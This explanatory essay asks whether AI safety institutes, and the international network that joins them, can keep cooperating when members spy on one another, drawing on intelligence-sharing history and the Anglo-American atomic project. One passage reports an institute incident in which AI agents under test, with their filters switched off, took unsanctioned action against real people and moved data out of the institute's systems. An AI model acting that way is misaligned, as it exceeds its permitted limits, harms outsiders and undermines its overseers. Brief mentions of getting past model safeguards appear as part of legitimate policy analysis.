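# Can international AI safety cooperation survive members spying on each other?

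## AI safety institutes, their network, and espionage between friendly states

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these bodies, which runs joint tests and shares some of the results. The members are allies or close partners, but some have a documented record of spying on one another. Whether their cooperation can last despite this depends in large part on what information the institutes hold and how much of it they have promised to share.

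### What a safety institute does

An institute's main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might set a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or ask it for help with a chemical weapon and record whether it refuses. A careless test makes a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators put much of their effort into elicitation, which uses prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out the model's full ability. Criminals can also use effective elicitation methods.

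*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes institutes that also do basic research and write guidance for industry, an unusual combination for a single government office. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and both institutes still test models.

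Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and test it without permission. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. In most countries, an institute can test such a model before its public release only if the developer agrees. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, spoke of commitments from all the leading developers, CSIS reported. The commitments had no statutory backing, and that autumn several of the companies were asking Congress to give the institute a legal basis. The European Union is an exception because its AI Act imposes evaluation duties on developers. The EU's AI Office, which represents it in the Network, helps to enforce the act.

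Access also varies in depth. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where a tester sends the model questions and sees only the answers, from white-box access, which opens the parameters, the training data and the development records. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internal workings. Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It also exposes more of the developer's secrets to anyone who breaks into the tester's systems, so developers give less access.

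Developers can withdraw the access they grant, and in 2026 allied governments lost access to some American models. Officials still have to request early testing. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, asked developers in the United States and China to open their models to independent testers before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

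### The Network

The Network grew out of bilateral agreements. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. The next month, at an AI summit in Seoul, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, proposed a wider group. Kenya got the last place, although Germany and Italy had signed the statement and looked like possible members.

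The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the American institute, lists the members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the members as technical organisations and gave them four technical priorities: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and including more countries and sharing information.

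Network members committed to share relevant research findings, results of domestic evaluations, approaches to interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". Each member judges for itself what is appropriate, so an institute can withhold a result without breaking its commitment, and its partners may never learn that the result exists. The British and American institutes had gone further in their own agreement, which covered access to the models themselves. Britain has since signed more such agreements, with Australia's institute in May 2026 and with Germany, which is outside the Network, in June.

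In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American institute's aims in taking part, and says that the institute, CAISI, will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, though less openly.

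Members agree on much about how to test, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, explain their methods and report uncertainty, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The same document lists what information to share and what to withhold as an open question. The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. For that meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons and techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recounts.

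### The three joint exercises

The Network's most concrete shared work is a series of joint tests.

| Published | What members tested | Who led | Others named | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, ability in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None | Co-led |
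| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea | Not named |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyber attacks | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cyber attacks) | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Not named |

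The third and largest exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. In the part led by Singapore, participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with some 1,200 simulated tools, and checked whether the agents leaked private information or went along with fraud. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (2025), one agent behaved safely in about 57 per cent of cases in its best language, and the other in about 35 per cent in its best. The best scores in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation were about 99 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the set of tasks was small and the models were different. Participants also tried using other models to judge the agents' behaviour. The two judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages.

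For the cyber part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on public collections of hacking problems under varied settings. Doubling the text that an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The teams found faults in the test machines for between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. Such findings are useful to every tester but nearly worthless to a spy, since the problems were public and both models were open.

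Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise. The United States is missing from the participants listed by UK AISI and in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It is also missing from the participants in the second exercise listed in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). None of these accounts gives a reason. The absence may be related to the change of administration in Washington in January 2025, since both exercises were published after it. The United States remained a member, however. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting at which the Network changed its name, and the July 2026 membership list still includes the United States.

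### How governments share secrets and spy on each other at once

Espionage means secretly collecting information without its holder's consent. Intercepting an AI safety institute's email is espionage, and so is recruiting one of its staff to copy files. Reading its published reports is not, even if the reader is unfriendly. States generally punish spying against themselves while spying on others, and no general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime.

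Intelligence sharing is the agreed exchange of secret information between governments. The best-known arrangement is the Five Eyes, which links Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but New Zealand belong to the Network. The sender chooses what to release and often removes details that would reveal the source.

Such exchanges rest on the third-party rule, which bars recipients from passing on or publishing shared information without the originator's consent. The rule was tested in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. British judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, argued in court that publication would damage the trust on which sharing depends. In February 2010 the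 Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, in large part because an American court had already made findings about the same treatment public.

Safety institutes work under a similar constraint, imposed by companies rather than governments. When an institute tests an unreleased model, much of what it learns belongs to the developer, which sets the terms of the institute's access. The institute may therefore not be free to warn its partners, even if it wants to.

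France and the United States, both members of the Network, show that states can share intelligence while one spies on the other. From 2002 to 2009 their intelligence officers worked together in Paris at a joint counterterrorism centre known as Alliance Base. In June 2015 WikiLeaks published documents, which it attributed to the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, describing the interception of French presidents' communications between 2006 and 2012. On that evidence, the cooperation and the spying overlapped for about three years. Both governments wanted to find terrorists, so they pooled what they knew, but the French government was not going to tell the United States everything it was thinking about policy.

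A safety institute holds information that every member would like to have, such as whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. It also holds information that members compete for, such as the methods a developer used to make the model so capable, which have commercial and strategic value.

### Why an institute would interest a foreign service

The obvious reason to spy on a safety institute is its access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has early access to leading systems and says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". An intelligence service that broke into the institute might therefore learn about several rival companies at once. Hurel and colleagues name seven risks in giving outsiders access, among them theft of the model, theft of a tester's credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended, and they list exploitation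 by state-sponsored actors among the dangers. Their paper, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Applying it to safety institutes is therefore an inference, but it seems fair because the institutes get the same kinds of access through the same kinds of accounts.

The weaknesses that testers find may be worth more to a spy than the models. A record of how someone got a model to help with a cyber attack is close to a set of instructions. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports a related warning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that attackers could steal tools meant to counter the misuse of AI and use them to work out how to evade detection. CAISI's mandate also includes looking for backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and a foreign government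 would want to know what CAISI had found in its own country's models.

Spies could also reach an institute's secrets through its staff. UK AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, with the level of security vetting depending on the role. That is a sensible policy for a body that needs rare skills, but it carries a risk. Developers already treat recruitment as a route for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to do so. Citing the *Financial Times*, the same article describes OpenAI hiring from the CIA and walling off parts of its offices. An institute that receives some of these companies' secrets has far less to spend on guarding them. Metreweli put UK AISI's share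 of global AI spending at 0.004 per cent.

Some institutes also have close ties to their own country's security agencies. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute when the Network changed its name, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The British government told Parliament that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community, and would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. GCHQ and the institute are partners in a Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024). At the Network's founding meeting, the US government announced a taskforce on AI and national security that the American institute would lead and that would include the NSA. France's institute,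 INESIA, works under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security.

These ties are useful because the people who know how cyber attacks work are mostly in such agencies, and an institute without them would run poor tests. But a partner that sends a new testing method to London or Washington has to consider that an intelligence agency may read it. The ties also make the institutes better targets, because a spy inside one might learn what the linked agency worries about.

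### Public evidence of spying on the institutes

A short search found no public case of one member spying on another's institute, but the British institute was the only one searched for by name. In one of the nearest cases, the accused state was China, which is not a member of the Network, and the warning concerned universities. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that a Chinese organisation was funding academic research on AI and other subjects on behalf of China's state security service. MI5 said that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to the organisation's projects.

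On 28 July 2026, the British institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a routine test of models' hacking ability. The activity looked at first like the work of an intruder, but UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to the AI agents under test, which had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see what they could do. According to the institute, no foreign service was involved. The incident shows that data can leave an institute's systems without permission, and that in this case the staff noticed and said so publicly.

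The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The oldest institutes have existed for only about three years, and the spying on French presidents became public nine years after the earliest reported interceptions. A government that catches a friend spying may also prefer to complain in private, or to say nothing and watch. It is safer to assume that some members have an interest in spying on one another's institutes and the means to do it, and to ask how much cooperation would survive if one of them were caught.

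## Four answers and the questions that divide them

Suppose one member of the Network broke into another's safety institute and the victim found out. Advocates of tolerance would carry on with the joint tests, because friendly states have always spied on one another. Advocates of restraint would want a promise to stop spying before they shared anything more. Some officials would keep sensitive results at home or among their closest partners. Advocates of protection would go on sharing, but through a body that can keep secrets, or only on subjects that reveal little.

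Most of these people were writing about wiretaps on a chancellor, nuclear treaties or war crimes trials rather than AI institutes, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a group of technical offices that compare test results.

### Tolerance: friendly states have always spied

Allies that fight terrorism together also collect intelligence on one another and treat it as ordinary work, according to *Relying on a Splintered Reed?* (2011) by Golan, an Israeli journalist and intelligence researcher. Golan cites James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who admitted that the United States had spied on its European allies and said it did so because they used bribes to win business from American companies. During the Second World War, the countries that spied on the United States most were its main allies, Britain and the Soviet Union, according to *The case for spying on friends*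 (2013), a newspaper column by Carafano, a defence analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The alliance won the war despite this spying. On this view, a newly discovered spy is no reason to cancel a joint test.

Spying among friends is common, but that does not show that they need to do it. Golan argues that they do, starting from the ways an ally can surprise them. It may become an enemy, leave the alliance, collapse, start a war without telling its partners, or fall to a revolution that its own leaders did not foresee. The French defeat of 1940 astonished Churchill, who asked himself why he had not known more about the state of the French army. Golan doubts that allies will volunteer such information. They withhold some of it to protect their sources, because their interests clash, or because they disagree about how the recipient will use it. Intelligence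 services also do not usually tell foreign colleagues how shaky their own governments are.

Relying on what a partner chooses to share can leave gaps. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA worked closely with the services of Egypt, Jordan, Tunisia and other Arab states, and cut back some of its own spying there so as not to offend them. After the uprisings of 2011, Edward Walker, a former American ambassador to Egypt, complained that the United States had become "far too overreliant" on its partners' networks, and Golan concluded that it had missed whatever those regimes would not see. A safety institute could miss things in a similar way. Its partner is an office of a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed, and may be slow to report that the country's leading developer has built something dangerous.

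Countries may also spy on friends to find leaks. Hostile services sometimes steal shared intelligence from the friend who received it, and Carafano argues that finding the leak may mean spying on that friend. *Can Spying on Allies Be Right?* (Stout 2013) gives a similar example from the Second World War, when Germany monitored Italian communications and warned the Italians that their ciphers were insecure. Stout, a former American intelligence officer, thinks spying on an ally can be reasonable when the two countries' interests diverge sharply, when spying protects an interest they share, or when the information sought is about a third country. If a hostile service had broken into one safety institute, every member that had sent it a test method would want to know. They might not have to spy to find out, though, since the institute would have its own reasons to look for the thief.

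Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, a law review essay on security treaties, went further and argued that spying makes some cooperation possible. Baker reasoned that a state that signs a treaty takes the risk that its partners will cheat. Treaties offer two safeguards. In verification, a state gathers evidence itself, and in assurance, its partner supplies the evidence. Both have weaknesses. Inspectors often arrive on agreed dates under agreed rules, so the host can prepare. India was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. Satellites also cannot see into closed buildings or reveal what leaders intend, and assurances come from a party with a motive to lie. Baker concluded that states are unlikely to risk a security agreement unless they can also check on their partners in secret. When a secret check confirms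 what a partner has promised, the state that did the checking trusts that partner more and will be readier to deal with it again.

Baker added that legislators may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their country, which leaves negotiators with weak inspection rules. Governments can sign anyway if they know their spies will make up for the weak rules. Allies can also pool what their spies learn. In 2003 eleven states agreed to exchange intelligence on the trade in weapons of mass destruction, and that October Italy seized nuclear components on their way to Libya after a tip from Britain and the United States.

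Baker justifies spying as a way to check whether promises are kept, but Network members have promised each other very little. They have agreed only to share what each considers appropriate, and a spy could hardly prove that a partner had broken such a commitment. The argument would be stronger if members made firmer promises, such as to warn each other within days of finding a dangerous ability in a model. Even then, it would not justify stealing developers' methods, the spying that safety institutes have most reason to fear, because that theft does not check whether anyone kept a promise.

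The evidence is also thin. Baker does not cite a state that signed a treaty because it knew it could spy. The essay's main example of the value of early detection is North Korea, which revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme in October 2002, eight years after an agreement meant to freeze its progress towards such weapons. Baker suggests that effective espionage might have uncovered the programme years earlier. But the United States was free to spy on North Korea during those eight years, and the agreement still failed.

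Lawyers disagree about a further premise, that international law neither endorses nor prohibits spying. Terry (2020), a German law professor, argues that peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful, whatever method the spy uses. According to Michigan Law's summary of his article, Steven Ratner, an international lawyer at the University of Michigan, argues that international law explicitly allows some spying, such as checking that states obey treaties, and does not ban the routine kind. If Terry is right, states' tolerance of spying is only a habit of not complaining, and any member could start complaining when it found a spy in its own institute.

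The position is weakest on what happens when the target finds out, which Baker's essay barely discusses. Stout discusses it and concedes that spying on a friend can be morally acceptable and still a mistake. His examples are American eavesdropping on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, which harmed relations between the two countries, and Israel's recruitment of Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, which he calls a political disaster for Israel.

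### Restraint: trust has to come first

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the affair of Merkel's phone in 2013. After another American spying scandal broke in Germany the following summer, Dempsey (2014) used *Judy Asks*, a column for the think tank Carnegie Europe, to ask five analysts whether the United States should spy on its allies. Three argued that such spying did more harm than good.

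Cornelius Adebahr argues that a government that spies on an ally does not trust it or believe that it could get the information by asking, and that the ally learns this when the spying is exposed. Everyone can also see the damage, while perhaps a handful of officials know what the spying achieved. Adebahr cited polls in which nine out of ten Germans, about four out of five French and Japanese people, and two out of three Britons disapproved of American spying on their country's leaders or citizens. France, Japan and Britain all belong to the Network. Americans disapproved by about six to four of their government's spying on Americans, but nearly half accepted its spying on the citizens of other countries.

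Public opinion matters because somebody has to defend cooperation to voters. Stephen Szabo, who ran the Transatlantic Academy, a research institute in Washington, wrote that nobody in Germany still wanted to be seen as close to America or to argue for almost any American policy. If he was right, exposed spying harms cooperation even on matters unrelated to what the spies were after. A minister who wanted to send test results to a partner's institute would have to justify it the same week that newspapers reported the partner's wiretaps. Szabo also rejected the excuse that everyone spies, because the United States claims to meet a higher standard than Russia or China. Henrik Heidenkamp of RUSI argued, more practically, that the United States increasingly depends on its allies, so the political damage from spying on them regularly seems to outweigh the benefits.

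Golan recommends studying allies closely, but he warns that treating an ally as an enemy can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This could happen between two institutes. If one suspected the other of spying and stopped sending its best results, the other might notice and wonder what its partner was hiding, and its government might spy to find out.

States sometimes limit their intelligence work to protect a friendship. In 1951 Israel and the United States reached an understanding on intelligence cooperation under which neither would spy on the other. Israel made a similar commitment after the Pollard affair, during which the two countries briefly suspended intelligence relations. The headquarters of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, barred its representative in Iran from contacting the Shah's opponents for fear of damaging relations with him. Golan also distinguishes methods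 that allies resent from those they tolerate. Allies consider agents, and wiretaps planted on their soil, illegitimate. They object less to satellites and other passive means, and they accept that diplomats and military attachés will read the newspapers and talk to people.

Members could draw such a line around the safety institutes without settling the whole question of espionage. They might promise not to recruit one another's staff or break into one another's systems, and leave published reports and conference talks open to everybody. Stout thinks informal rules of this sort, which he calls "safer spying", are the best anyone can hope for, but he advises against counting on them. He notes that in arms control, states have easily given up weapons nobody wanted, such as nuclear missiles on the seabed. Institutes may face the same difficulty, because members would readily promise not to steal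 results they could get by asking, but would hesitate to promise the same for the secrets of an unreleased model.

Advocates of restraint have the most trouble explaining how anyone would check a promise not to spy. The FBI accused Israeli intelligence representatives of illegal espionage in the United States in 1952 and 1953, within about two years of the understanding that ruled it out. A state that keeps its word cannot easily prove it, and the surest way to learn whether a partner has stopped spying is to spy on its intelligence services. Carafano lists learning how much friends are spying, and what they have found out, among the legitimate reasons to spy on them.

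The damage may also fade. Ian Bond, another of Dempsey's analysts, observed that the exposure of Israel's agent in American naval intelligence had only a limited effect on wider relations. The five analysts wrote while the German scandal was still fresh, so their comments show the anger well but are poor evidence of how long it lasted. Bond thought a government could spy on its friends if it was sure that they were hiding something worth stealing, that they were unlikely to catch it, and that a convincing show of contrition would restore relations if they did. Roderick Parkes of the Polish Institute of International Affairs defended the American spying outright. He argued that Germany had become harder to predict as it took on more responsibility, so Washington had reason to find out what Berlin was thinking. He also thought others were justified in spying on the United States, because it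 was no longer reliable either.

### Holding back: sensitive results stay at home

The case for holding back comes mostly from American officials, who made it in 2026 in orders, letters and remarks to reporters. They were talking about access to models, but their reasons apply to test results as well.

The officials saw the strongest models as a matter of national security. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order stating that the abilities of such models "introduce new national security considerations", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). They reasoned that a model that can find and exploit flaws in computer systems is most dangerous before defenders have fixed those flaws. That month the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export controls. An official explained to Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026),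 that another company had claimed to have got past the safeguards on one of them. The model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, the official said, and that might take only a few weeks.

For the same reason, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and added more bluntly that it was "because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Only some partners would get access next, and not all at the same time. At a summit in June, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed wider access for "trusted partners", a term that could cover countries or companies,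 as Republic World reported in *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

Test results call for the same caution. A report that explains how a model broke into a network helps attackers, even those without the model, until someone fixes the vulnerability. Whoever holds the report would therefore fix their own systems first, tell their closest partners next, and tell everyone else later or never. Each new recipient also gives thieves another place to steal the report from, as in Carafano's example of intelligence stolen from a friend. A holder can have these concerns without suspecting an ally of bad faith. The officials quoted in these accounts did not mention spying by allies, and an honest partner with poor security would worry them just as much.

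This kind of security reason for withholding results gets weaker once the defenders have done their work. By October the administration had dropped its request to the companies, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But officials also gave reasons that have no natural end. A government that withholds results to keep its lead will do so for as long as it is ahead, and Trump told an interviewer that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". Axios wrote in *Trump puts allies on notice* that allies would have to get used to Washington treating them as trusted partners only in some cases. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI, Revell (2026) reported in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*.

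The motives may have been even more mixed. Officials described the June controls as a security measure unrelated to the administration's other disputes with Anthropic, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, linked them to his own criticism of the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). When a government gives conflicting accounts like these, its partners cannot tell how much of its reason is security.

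Critics of holding back mostly argue that it drives partners away. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Washington's willingness to abruptly cut off foreign access to its best models made nonsense of its own programme to export American AI (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) warned that foreign governments could conclude that they should not build their future on American technology. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, pointed out that many already wanted AI of their own and were growing frustrated with the United States. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and build around it where they could not.

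Keeping models from the British institute also harms safety. It removes a well-equipped tester when testing matters most; Stan notes that Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. And if Adebahr is right that governments spy on friends when they expect to learn nothing by asking, each refusal to share gives an ally a new reason to spy.

### Protection: sharing in ways that keep secrets

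Some advocates of protection think the trouble lies in having only two choices, silence and publicity. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) calls information sensitive if spreading it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever revealed it. The holder of sensitive information faces a disclosure dilemma if it also wants others to know and act on it, for example to expose a government that is breaking the rules. If either condition is missing, the choice is easy. The table applies this scheme to AI tests, which the book does not cover.

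| | Wide release would do the holder no harm | Wide release would harm the holder |
|---|---|---|
| **The holder gains if others know** | It publishes. Example: a model follows safety rules less well in some languages | Disclosure dilemma. Example: a particular prompt gets an unreleased model to help with a weapon |
| **The holder gains nothing if others know** | It has no reason to bother. Example: the layout of a test machine | It keeps quiet. Example: a developer's training method, seen during a test |

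In one of the book's examples of the harm, Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The photographs alerted Serbian leaders, who went back and destroyed mass graves to scatter the evidence. Removing the sensitive details does not solve the problem, because the details make the claim believable, and Carnegie and Carson note that states and firms have motives to lie. If an institute announced that a foreign company's model could help build a weapon but refused to explain how it knew, it would not be believed either. The American institute has undertaken to advocate for its country's interests in the Network, so a partner could reasonably wonder whether a warning about a competitor served those interests.

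Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation with a "confidentiality system". Whoever holds sensitive material gives it only to the organisation, which checks it and publishes its conclusion but keeps the details secret. The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia worked this way. After it adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, American officials gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

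In the book, disclosure is useful because it settles whether someone has broken a rule, but the Network has few rules to break. AI safety institutes would instead gain from giving a warning that partners act on, which is a weaker incentive. Someone would also have to run the organisation. Britain coordinates the Network, but it has its own AI companies and an institute closely tied to GCHQ, so other members might not trust it with their secrets.

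Carnegie and Carson acknowledge the limits of confidentiality systems. An organisation earns a reputation for security slowly and has to maintain it, and its secrecy is hard to reconcile with demands that international bodies be transparent. Governments can also still choose which secrets to hand over, so a state could report the faults of a rival's models and keep quiet about its own. Those who prefer to hold back object that a shared repository would gather the secrets that spies now have to collect from ten places, and that any member sending staff to work there could send a spy.

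Other researchers would avoid the need for a vault by choosing what to work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers countries such as the United States and China, so its assumptions about a partner's motives are suitably harsh. It examines whether joint work on each subject could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the partner catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or networks, or let the partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

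Bucknall and colleagues judge two of their four subjects easier for cooperation: research on ways to verify claims, and the writing of common protocols. They base this on what each activity makes participants reveal. Verification confirms something one party has already said, which need not uncover anything new. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of a resolution fixed in advance. Protocols record what everyone already knows. Shared evaluations carry more risk, because elicitation methods can also make a model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some systems now include the instruction as standard. Joint testing can also give partners privileged access to the models and the test systems.

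Rivals have shared safety technology before when doing so revealed few secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

The weakness of this approach is that cooperating only on subjects that reveal little may bring few benefits. A common protocol for reporting incidents is useful, but Japan or Kenya would not learn from it that a model due for release next week can help someone make a nerve agent. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each field, and they say that countries need not avoid the riskier ones. They also point out that a determined partner could still do harm in a safer field. Someone who helps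 build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

### Six questions on which the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the first question is whether alliances survive the discovery that members spied on each other. All sides agree that a spying scandal does harm. Advocates of tolerance expect the anger to pass and practical cooperation to continue, while advocates of restraint expect the damage to spread to work unrelated to spying. Past scandals can show how long the damage lasted, whether it reached technical agencies, and what the offending government had to offer to repair it.

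Carnegie and Carson's remedy depends on whether shared bodies can keep secrets. Outsiders may steal them, but the more awkward danger is that a member will use the body as cover for its own spying. For example, a government might use a joint test to look at a partner's systems. Frequent spying of this kind would strengthen the case for holding back, while evidence that inspection bodies have recovered from it would strengthen the case for a shared vault.

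Everyone except the officials who favour holding back needs reliable access to models. Spying is only one of several threats to that access, since developers and their governments can both cut it off. A country whose institute loses early access has fewer results to share and less to lose by offending its partners, which weakens one of the main restraints on spying.

How much a result gives away may vary more than any of the four camps assumes. A score reveals less than the method that produced it, and a test of an open model reveals less than a test of a closed one. If institutes can separate the harmless part of a result from the dangerous part, they can share only the harmless part. But that won't help if the harmless part persuades nobody, as Carnegie and Carson fear.

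Baker's argument also assumes that it helps to know what a partner is doing. He describes the favorable case, in which the spy confirms that the partner told the truth. A spy in an AI institute might instead report that the partner's companies are a year ahead, and the spy's government might then tell its own companies to hurry and skip some tests. The question of whether such knowledge calms or alarms governments applies equally to open sharing, because a friendly briefing can include the same news.

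The last question is whether members can check one another's claims without disclosing the information behind them. Good methods would remove Baker's main justification for spying and let cautious governments confirm a finding without handing over the details. They would help advocates of restraint less, because no technique proves that a foreign intelligence service has stopped reading someone's email. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposed hardware that would confirm how much computing power a developer has used, but call the work nascent.

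## What happened to alliances when spying was exposed

Each alliance described below survived the discovery that a member had spied on its partner or had failed to screen out another country's spy. But the partners found it harder to protect their most sensitive joint work. After the Second World War, Britain and the United States took nearly twelve years to resume full sharing of nuclear secrets, and spying was one of several reasons. Their atomic project is the closest parallel to the safety institutes because it was also joint work on a strategic technology that one partner came to dominate.

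### Two spies in the atomic project

Britain decided before the United States did to build an atomic bomb. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead in the science, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. The minister in charge warned that British research was "a dwindling asset", and the Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists in. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled the work and barred both countries from telling anyone else about it.

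Two of the British scientists on the project were passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, which was then an ally of both countries. Neither man spied for Britain, so the case is weak evidence of how a government reacts when a partner steals its secrets. It is better evidence of how a government reacts when a partner's vetting fails, and a safety institute's vetting could fail too.

Alan Nunn May, a physicist at the project's Montreal laboratory, gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium and wrote a general report on what he knew. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in late 1945 with papers that exposed a spy ring in Canada. A British court sentenced May to ten years in prison.

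Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis, did far more damage. The British certified that he could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1944 Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The committee's staff estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. One of the three was the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who fled east in 1950, though the staff could not show that he had spied before he left.

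American codebreakers found a lead to Fuchs in intercepted Soviet messages, and the United States passed it to Britain. The source was sensitive, and the conviction rested solely on Fuchs's confession, according to the National Archives in London. He told an interrogator in January 1950 that he had spied since 1942, as MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* recounts, and he received the maximum sentence of 14 years. So the two countries' security services worked well together on the case that did the most harm to their nuclear talks.

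### What the spies changed in 1946

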